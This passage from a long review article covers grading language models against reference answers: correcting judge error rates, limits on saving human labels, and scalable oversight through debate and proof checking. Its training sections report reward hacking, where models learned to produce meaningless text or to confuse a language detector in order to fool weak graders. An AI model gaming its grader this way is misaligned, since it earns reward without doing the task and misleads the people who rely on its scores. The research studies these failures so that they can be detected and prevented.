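| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The correction divides by s − f, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma, so it magnified sampling errors.

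The judge saw neither the reference nor the candidate's final answer, so its error rates were much higher than a good matcher's. But the problem can arise with better judges too. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in s − f between the two candidates, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind when the two were almost exactly equal. Failing to detect a difference in error rates therefore isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both candidates.

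The error rates also need new estimates when the grader changes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in a grader that checks work against a list of criteria. F1 did not change significantly, but on each pass through the data the new grader wrongly accepted about 92 fewer criteria and wrongly rejected 155 more.

### Using a small sample of human labels

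To estimate s and f, researchers have people mark a random sample of the candidate's answers and compare those marks with the grader's. The grader's pass rate on the right answers estimates s, and its pass rate on the wrong answers estimates f. For a strong candidate, f is hard to estimate because few answers are wrong. A sample of 200 from Model B would contain only about 14 wrong answers.

The people labeling the answers also have to decide whether each one is true, because labels based on the reference would leave the reference's errors in the corrected score. Labeling therefore takes a lot of work on the questions where references are most doubtful.

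A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need s and f. It starts with the candidate's accuracy in the human-labelled sample and uses the grader to estimate whether that sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the answers in the sample but only 87% of all the candidate's answers. The sample was probably a little easy, so the method lowers the human estimate by λ times the three-point difference. The original version uses λ = 1. A later version chooses λ to minimise the uncertainty, so it relies less on a poor grader. The best value is about 0.91 for Model A and 0.51 for Model B.

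These are the approximate 95% margins of error for the two invented models, in percentage points, with 200 human labels for each and an unlimited number of grader verdicts:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±3.5 |
| Correction with estimated s and f | ±1.5 | ±3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.4 | ±2.6 |

For Model B, correcting the grader's score is slightly worse than using only the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which this happens. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

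Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the older correction. But prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different proportion of right answers, provided that s and f don't change. That helps when the same candidate takes a harder test, but Model B shows why s and f may change when the labels come from another candidate.

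Prediction-powered inference can also fail when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true value of 4.8. Even with the good graders in the invented example, 200 labels for each model leave a margin of about ±2.9 points on B's three-point lead, which is barely small enough to show that B is better.

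Without correction, high agreement can make a false result look convincing. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw numerical scores were most likely to show a difference that didn't exist when agreement with people was "almost perfect" by many common measures. A plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. The risk was smaller, but still present, for yes-or-no verdicts when agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction. That is a bare minimum, since only about one in 15 of Model B's answers would be wrong.

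Other methods try to use scarce labels more efficiently. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs, which might suit a grader that is unreliable on only some forms of answer. For panels of judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that using labels to correct the whole panel's combined verdict usually works better than dropping the least accurate judges.

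### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a grader can save in principle. In their setup, people and the grader both mark a random sample of answers as right or wrong, and the grader alone marks any number of further answers. The estimate must be unbiased and can use only the marks, not the content of the questions.

Their argument has three steps. First, the best version of prediction-powered inference makes each human label worth up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones. Second, no other unbiased method can do better under these conditions. Third, if the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right, ρ² is at most one half, so each human label is worth at most two, however many answers the grader marks.

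A grader that passes every answer is right exactly as often as the candidate is, so the theorem covers graders that are no more accurate than one that passes everything. Such graders can still provide some information. Suppose 5 of a candidate's 100 answers are wrong, and the grader fails those 5 and 5 right ones. It grades 95 answers correctly, as it would by passing them all, but half of the answers it fails are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Here ρ² is 0.47, so each label is worth 1.9 labels without the grader.

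Real savings have mostly stayed below the limit, even when the judge was stronger than the candidate. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used each judge's own answers in place of the references. With ordinary yes-or-no marks, each label was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 100 labelled conversations combined with a model's verdicts were worth 143 to 157 human labels.

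### Whether a correct reference escapes the limit

The theorem compares the grader's agreement to the candidate's accuracy, not the two models' abilities. Dorner and colleagues relate this comparison to ability by considering tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. They note that the limit need not hold where judging is much easier, as it can be when the grader matches an answer to a correct reference.

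Dorner and colleagues' original theorem does not cover Model A's grader, which misgrades 1.1% of the answers while the candidate gets 10% wrong. With this grader, each human label is worth up to 8.8 labels used alone. They also give a limit for graders that make fewer mistakes than the candidate. If the grader makes ε times as many, a label is worth at most 2/ε, or about 18 for Model A. Model B's grader makes 0.95 times as many mistakes as the candidate, so it is only just outside the original theorem, and each label is worth at most 1.9. Both graders have the correct references, but only Model A's matches answers to them reliably enough to save many human labels.

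The advantage also shrinks as candidates improve. A grader that passes 99% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones is far more accurate than a candidate that scores 90%. When the candidate reaches 99%, the same grader makes slightly more mistakes than the candidate, and the factor-of-two limit applies again. Avoiding that limit requires the grader's error rate to fall along with the candidate's.

Faulty references limit how far the grader's error rate can fall. If 3% of references are wrong, even a perfect matcher makes more mistakes than the candidate once the candidate's true accuracy passes about 97.1%. Above that point, right answers marked wrong because of bad references outnumber the candidate's real mistakes. At a true accuracy of 99%, combining the matcher's grades with human labels would make each label worth only about 1.3 labels used alone. A stronger grader that still followed the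 references wouldn't raise that figure, but correcting the references would.

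## When a model is trained against the grader

In a benchmark, the grader's mistakes affect only the score. In training they also affect the candidate, because each verdict changes the model that writes the next answers. *Reinforcement learning* with a reference-based grader repeats four steps:

1. The candidate writes several answers to the same question.
2. The grader compares each answer with the reference.
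3. Answers that match earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The training program adjusts the candidate's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, a widely used method, takes the average over the answers to one question. If they all pass or all fail, the candidate learns nothing from that question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 questions per round with eight answers to each, so a round could require 8,192 verdicts.

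*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a candidate can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes from repeated rewards alone, without seeing the grader's code or prompt. Any kind of answer that passes more often than average tends to become more common, whether or not it is right. An error rate measured before training can therefore go out of date even if the grader stays the same. Suppose the grader always passes one rare kind of wrong answer, which makes up 0.1% of the candidate's wrong answers, and passes 1% of the rest. Its false-accept rate is about 1.1%, and a test set with 1,000 wrong answers would contain about one of the rare kind. If training raises that kind to 90% of the wrong answers, the false-accept rate rises to about 90%. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

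### Random errors and the learning signal

Some errors give the candidate nothing to exploit. Suppose the grader passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, chosen at random. If a share p of the candidate's answers to a question is right, the average reward is f + p(s − f). Right answers earn (1 − p)(s − f) more than this on average, and wrong answers earn p(s − f) less. With a perfect grader, the differences would be 1 − p and p. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by

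J = s − f = 1 − (false-reject rate) − (false-accept rate).

Grading errors also shrink the measured gap between two candidates by this factor. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the same formula and notes that GRPO adds a further factor because it divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects a whole training run. The candidate improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. In their theory, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader. False rejects do the most harm near the end. When almost every answer passes, the standard deviation is small, so the rare failure counts heavily. Random false rejects keep the standard deviation up, and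 the share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, instead of 1/t².

Experiments with random errors mostly support the theory. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, with a 20% chance for each question that all its verdicts would be reversed. The final score was within one point of the score without errors, although the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three points. But real training runs have a fixed budget, so errors that only slow learning can still lower the final score. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

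### Right answers that rule-based checkers miss

Real graders don't err at random. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o judge whether each one matched its reference. They then ran three rule-based checkers. The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker accepted when the answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weights reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate collection covering science and other subjects.

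| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that each checker passed were right. The 86% average in the paper's introduction matches the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings. Math-Verify averages 93% on the four mathematics sets. It made many more false accepts among the disputed answers that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, probably because those answers were more complicated and the sample contained only disagreements.

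The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger candidates. Math-Verify passed an average of 92% of the right answers from two reasoning models and a clearly higher share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the hard questions, whose answers are harder for rules to compare. The gap is therefore partly due to the questions, but as a candidate improves in training, more of its new right answers still earn no reward.

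### A more accurate grader that made training worse

To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built hybrids in which Math-Verify graded first and a language model rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. They tried an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the answers Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. On DeepscaleR, the fine-tuned hybrid accepted 97% of correct answers, and 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

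The researchers then used the graders to train Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of results show its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows its score on GPQA-Diamond:

| Source of the reward | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
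| With General-Verifier, another team's grader | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The fine-tuned grader was more accurate than the model it came from, but training against it gave a worse result on DeepscaleR. On the other two collections, the result was worse than with Math-Verify alone, and on science the candidate ended slightly below where it had started. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the later collapse.

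To find the cause, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepscaleR, GPT-4o and the training grader agreed closely until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, while the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts later fell steeply. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards had diverged by step 400. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps and the gap reached about 0.2, so the training grader was passing roughly 20 more answers per 100 than GPT-4o did. Most of the responses exploiting the fine-tuned grader were meaningless text.

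The researchers then tested many graders on deliberately worthless responses. Graders that write out their reasoning before the verdict often passed them, and one small mathematics model passed 78% of one type. The xVerify graders, which give a verdict directly, passed at most 1.1% of any of the six main types. When the 3-billion-parameter xVerify supplied the second opinion in a training run, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

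Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to influence the grader. This is plausible, but xVerify was also trained on different data, and they ran only one such experiment. However, graders are more accurate on ordinary answers when they reason first, and xVerify models marked more than a third of the right answers wrong in an earlier test on advanced mathematics. Even so, a grader that is too strict on a benchmark may be safer for training.

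### What each error teaches the candidate

A false reject pushes the candidate towards answers that the grader recognises. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested an extreme case by adding errors to a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one candidate learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other learned to confuse the language detector. Both took longer to learn, but neither earned any reward for a wrong sum.

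False rejects can still do lasting harm. If a grader fails every right answer to a question, all the answers earn the same reward and the candidate can't learn from that question. Training then favors questions whose answers are easy to compare. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which using a second model to recover wrongly rejected answers raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

A false accept directly rewards the wrong behavior. In another test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any number within a fixed percentage of the right one, either 10% or 100%. Both tolerances were far wider than the 1% that Chandak and colleagues allowed. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned the same reward and progress stopped. When the researchers accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer false accepts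 at the start, but the candidates ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The harm also depends on what the candidate does to earn the undeserved reward. Egashira and colleagues made the checker pass any response containing a chosen word. According to the figures Gupta and Joshi give, accuracy was 85.6% under a perfect checker. It stopped rising at 64.3% when the chosen word accompanied normal working, and fell to 0.6% when the word accompanied a method that usually produced wrong answers.

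Wrong answers that a grader accepts on many questions are especially dangerous. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When every question had a different accepted wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 questions had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The 16% is uncertain because one of the ten runs collapsed. The checker accepted equally many wrong answers in both cases, but all the questions update the same parameters, so training on the other 63 questions discourages an answer that passes on only one, but not an answer that passes on all 64. Meaningless text that fools a grader on many questions resembles the shared wrong answer.

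A wrong reference is usually closer to the first, because it rewards a wrong answer to only one question, but it still harms training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced references with the candidate's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but their experiment can't show which error is worse because they applied each error to all the answers to a question at once. If only the false rejects occur, every answer to the question fails, and if only the false accepts occur, every answer passes. The candidate learns nothing from the question in either case, so swapping the two rates makes no difference.

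### Hybrids, stronger graders and audits

Hybrid graders, which combine rules with a language model, recover right answers but can still be exploited. The best hybrid in Huang and colleagues' DeepscaleR experiments added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time, but the grader that the candidate exploited was also part of a hybrid. Because an answer passes if either part accepts it, the rule-based part cannot block a false accept by the language model.

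A model improves more when it is trained against a stronger grader. Plesner and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter candidate against each of two language models, which had to predict whether its code would pass a set of tests. The candidate's score started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 when the real tests supplied the reward, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. With the 4-billion-parameter grader, the score then fell to 0.652 while the rewards from the grader kept rising. They ran each grader only once, and predicting test results is harder than matching an answer to a reference.

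Even a large grader can pass worthless responses. Huang and colleagues found that the general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model passed an average of 1.2% of them, while the mathematics version of the same size passed 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the general-purpose model passed 66.8%. The two studies used different responses and prompts. Huang and colleagues' basic prompt included an instruction to fail nonsensical answers, which may explain part of the difference.

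Audits before training can catch some bad graders. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain decisions about access to computer systems, a task for which a program can calculate the true quality of each explanation. They first measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it was too generous overall. Among graders that misranked equally often, generous ones did more damage than harsh ones. One language-model grader that passed the audit did no measurable harm. A bad audit result is a warning, but the candidate won't necessarily exploit the grader. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the off-the-shelf grader and General-Verifier accepted many worthless responses, but the candidate didn't exploit either.

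Audits during training can detect exploitation, as the comparison with GPT-4o did, so that researchers know when to stop. Stopping early wouldn't have rescued the Skywork-OR1 run, because even its best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the model trained with Math-Verify alone. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step prevented most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the candidate kept the behavior that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct work.

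Researchers can also train the grader on responses that have fooled it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false accepts, but a new search found responses that the improved graders still passed 9% to 31% of the time.

### Which results depend on a weak grader

The clearest cases of exploitation involve weak graders. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the candidate had 7 billion parameters and the grader it exploited had 1.5 billion. A stronger grader would probably have rejected most of the meaningless text. That could be enough to keep the candidate from learning to produce it. In a simplified version of Li, Pandey and Chen's theory, a wrong answer becomes more common during training only if it passes on a larger share of questions than the candidate's overall pass rate. Text that passes 1% of the time would not become more common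 if the candidate already earns a reward on half the questions. But this rule applies only to a single answer repeated across questions, and a stronger candidate might learn different ways to get wrong answers past the grader on different questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that their candidate was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf grader.

Other results don't depend on the grader's strength. The formula for J applies to any grader with random errors, and a strong grader that follows a wrong reference still rewards the wrong answer. The false rejects of rule-based checkers come from their rules, so a better language model helps only if it reviews the rejected answers. Egashira and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when any grader has an error that the candidate can learn to trigger, but they don't show how often strong graders have such errors.

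Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence on whether reference-based graders become less accurate as the model being graded improves. That is still a hypothesis, and almost all the published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

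## What reference matching can and cannot do for scalable oversight

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The overseer may be a person or an older model. Its verdicts can supply a training reward or help someone decide whether to rely on an answer.

A small, recent grader with a correct reference can mark short answers about as well as a person. Scalable oversight needs weak graders that can assess strong candidates, so these results suggest that references might let weak models supervise candidates far more capable than themselves.

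The claim about small graders holds for short answers to questions with one right answer, even when the grader couldn't have answered the question. Krumdick and colleagues found that references helped graders most on questions the graders had themselves got wrong. Few experiments have paired a weak grader with a much stronger candidate, so there is less evidence about large capability gaps.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out whoever wrote the reference. When a small model correctly fails an answer to a doctoral-level question, the knowledge comes from the expert who solved it. The overseer is the expert and the small model together, and on that question the expert was no weaker than the candidate. The small model is valuable because it can reuse one expert solution for thousands of verdicts, but this doesn't let it supervise work that no person can do.

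Oversight is most needed for tasks where nobody has a correct answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) notes that developers who had correct answers would use them directly instead of relying on a model's judgment. Its examples of tasks without such answers include summarizing long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. How much reference matching can help therefore depends on where a reference could come from.

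### Where a reference can come from

Experts can write a reference only if they can solve the problem and have the time. Even specialists make mistakes, as the physics benchmarks showed. Once candidates can solve problems that no expert can, experts won't be able to write references for those problems.

For a forecast or a research plan, a reference answer may become available later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a benchmark where six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff. The score depends on how closely the proposals match what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. This assumes that the researchers chose well, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that most mismatches were probably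 weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, although the reviewers may share the tastes of the researchers who wrote the papers.

Choosing an outcome to measure is also difficult. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations, but acknowledges that this may be a flawed measure of a good project. Other outcomes come too late to be useful. An overseer deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait to see whether it causes harm.

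A computer-checked proof comes closest to solving the problem for the questions it covers. A program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This checker can be far simpler than the model that found the proof, and it needs no reference. But it checks only the formal statement it is given, so somebody has to translate the question into that statement correctly. If a candidate must prove that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Most questions about whether a research plan is wise or a summary is fair have no formal statement.

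A stronger model can write references for a weaker grader, as GPT-5.6 did for Subramanian's decision models. This approach assumes that the stronger model is right and that developers can trust it. It works for supervising older or smaller models, but no stronger model exists to write references for the strongest one.

One response to that problem is a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied such chains in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using four games: debate, Mafia, a wargame and a search for backdoors in code. They measured the gap between players with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but all the rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A longer chain narrows each gap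 but adds links that can fail. If four links each hold 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain holds about 66% of the time.

### The grader's own attempt as the reference

A grader with no outside reference can write its own answer to the question and compare it with the one it is grading. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judges, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, on answers from three other models.

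The judges first reasoned about each answer without a reference. Whether a judge could answer a question itself was a poor predictor of whether it correctly judged another model's answer. After controlling for whether the answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers the judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

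When each judge used its own answer as the reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. The method nearly guarantees a higher correlation, because a judge that compares answers with its own will usually be correct where its own answer is right and will reject correct answers where its own is wrong. Lin and colleagues present the higher correlation as a benefit, since a developer can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only when the judge could answer more than half the questions itself, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets.

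The candidates in this study were also weaker than most of the judges, whereas in scalable oversight the judge is the weaker model. Suppose a judge answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the candidate gets those 60 right and 30 more. A judge that matches against its own answers will pass the 60 and reject the other 30 right answers. It will also reject any of the candidate's ten wrong answers that differ from its own, so at least three quarters of the answers it rejects are right. That share grows as the candidate improves. Using the judge's verdicts as the training reward would push the candidate to copy the judge's mistakes.

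If a second strong model writes the reference, the judge would still pass any wrong answer that the reference shares with the candidate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that model judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a second strong model's reference is less independent than one might hope.

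*QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, shows how such overlap can arise. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the marking criteria, Gemini 3.0 Pro verified them, and both were also among the seven judges. An error the two models share could enter the criteria and go unnoticed in the grading. The researchers also compared the judges' marks with human marks, which is the only way such an error could be exposed.

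### Proofs, which have no short answer to match

A mathematical proof is a useful intermediate case. It is either valid or not, but two valid proofs of one theorem may have almost nothing in common. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Mathematicians with PhD-level training went through each proof and recorded whether it was valid and where it failed. The researchers then gave judges only the problem and the proof. These are the results for five of them, with the share of undergraduate problems that each model could prove itself:

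| Judge | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Three of these judges accepted at least half of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 could prove nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at rejecting invalid proofs. These rates are worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs on which an automatic checker had given inconsistent verdicts.

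Some correct verdicts also had the wrong reasons behind them. When Kong and colleagues required a judge to identify the errors as well, the share of invalid proofs that judges handled correctly fell by 12.3 points on average. The best overall score was then 65.1, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on valid and invalid proofs.)

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to score the judges' explanations, giving it the experts' analysis of each proof. Its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model judged the proofs without that analysis, it scored only 47.9. The two figures use different measures, and comparing an explanation with an expert's analysis is a different task from judging a proof. Still, a model that proved 2.2% of the doctoral problems could reliably tell whether another model had found the same flaw as an expert.

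This success depends on more expert work than an ordinary benchmark requires. One short reference answer can be used to grade every response to a question, but these experts had to analyze each proof separately, and a new proof of the same theorem would need a new analysis.

A reference solution is cheaper, since one can be used to grade many proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best inexpensive open-weights judges, given such solutions, agreed with pass-or-fail marks about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The paper cites other work in which cheap judges trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy, and attributes the difference in results to the reference solution. A reference can therefore compensate for a weaker grader on proofs too, as long as someone has already proved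 the theorem.

The grader has to avoid treating the reference as the only acceptable proof, as o3-mini sometimes did when grading university students. One grading prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls the reference solution "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". A proof that follows the reference should pass, but the grader has to judge a proof that takes another route on its own merits, at least partly without the reference.

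Kong and colleagues tried to make judging itself more reliable. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert analyses, had it check each proof eight times, and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. Before training, the model accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and rejected 38.7% of invalid ones. If each check erred independently at those rates, eight checks would catch 98% of invalid proofs but also reject about a third of valid ones. Repeated checks by one model probably share many errors, so they would catch fewer invalid proofs and reject fewer valid ones than this estimate. The trained system scored 82.1 on new proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5. It can run without an expert, but it learned from about 2,000 expert analyses.

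### Dividing a judgment into points

A long answer may have no single reference, but parts of it may. The prompt in *QED-Nano* comes with a seven-point marking scheme that lists steps that earn credit and errors that lose it. Each item is a small reference, so a grader that can't assess a whole proof may still be able to tell whether the proof establishes a particular lemma.

The approach can also be used outside mathematics. An overseer could divide a report on a safety experiment into questions about whether the test data was separate from the training data, whether the figures in the text match the logs, and whether the cited study's findings are reported correctly. A program or a junior researcher can look up the answers to some of these. Subramanian's small graders also did better with a checklist than with a single reference when judging whether a response followed precise instructions.

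Dividing the grading into separate points helps only if each point becomes much easier to grade. Suppose an answer must satisfy ten points and the grader decides each one correctly 95% of the time. If the grader's errors are independent, it will fail a fully correct answer about 40% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. At 99% accuracy per point, the figure drops to about 10%.

A list of points also has to include the ones that matter. Kong and colleagues had experts distinguish errors that destroy an argument from slips that a small correction would fix, and found that the earliest error in a proof is often only a slip. A grader that only counted errors would miss the difference. An answer can also satisfy every item and still fail for a reason that nobody anticipated. This becomes more likely as candidates produce work unlike anything the people who wrote the list have seen. Writing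 the list therefore takes some of the expertise that the overseer lacks, though usually less than doing the task.

### Research proposals, which have only opinions to match

Some judgments are hard even with this approach. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

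Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they used scores from other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These researchers agreed with the first about which proposal was better 77% of the time.

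The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance and the other models weren't clearly above it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

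Part of the problem was that the motivating question influenced the models' judgments too much. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 whose proposals came from the same question. The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

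The labels are less secure than a reference answer. Before the discussions and the filtering, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, so most pairs in the original collection had hardly any shared opinion to match. When a model disagrees with the labels, it may be wrong, or other experts might defend its choice. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But the 92 pairs are the clear cases, and a judge that can't predict the researchers' confident preferences on those is a poor substitute for them.

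*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar gap on other research proposals. AI judges' rankings agreed less with a human panel's than individual reviewers' rankings did, even where the judges' scores were close to the panel's average. The comparison may overstate how closely the reviewers agreed with the panel if the panel's average included their own rankings.

### Debate in place of a reference

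When no reference exists, an overseer can ask another strong model to look for mistakes. In *debate*, two models argue before a weaker judge, and in *consultancy*, the usual comparison, one model argues alone. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole problem. On these tasks, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions directly.

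Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates success from failure. One model proposed a solution, and the judge had to decide whether it was correct, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with it. The first three rows below are programming problems and the last two are ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on grids. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 on right answers and on wrong ones:

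| Candidate and critic | Judge | Solved by candidate | Solved by judge | Change from consultancy to debate |
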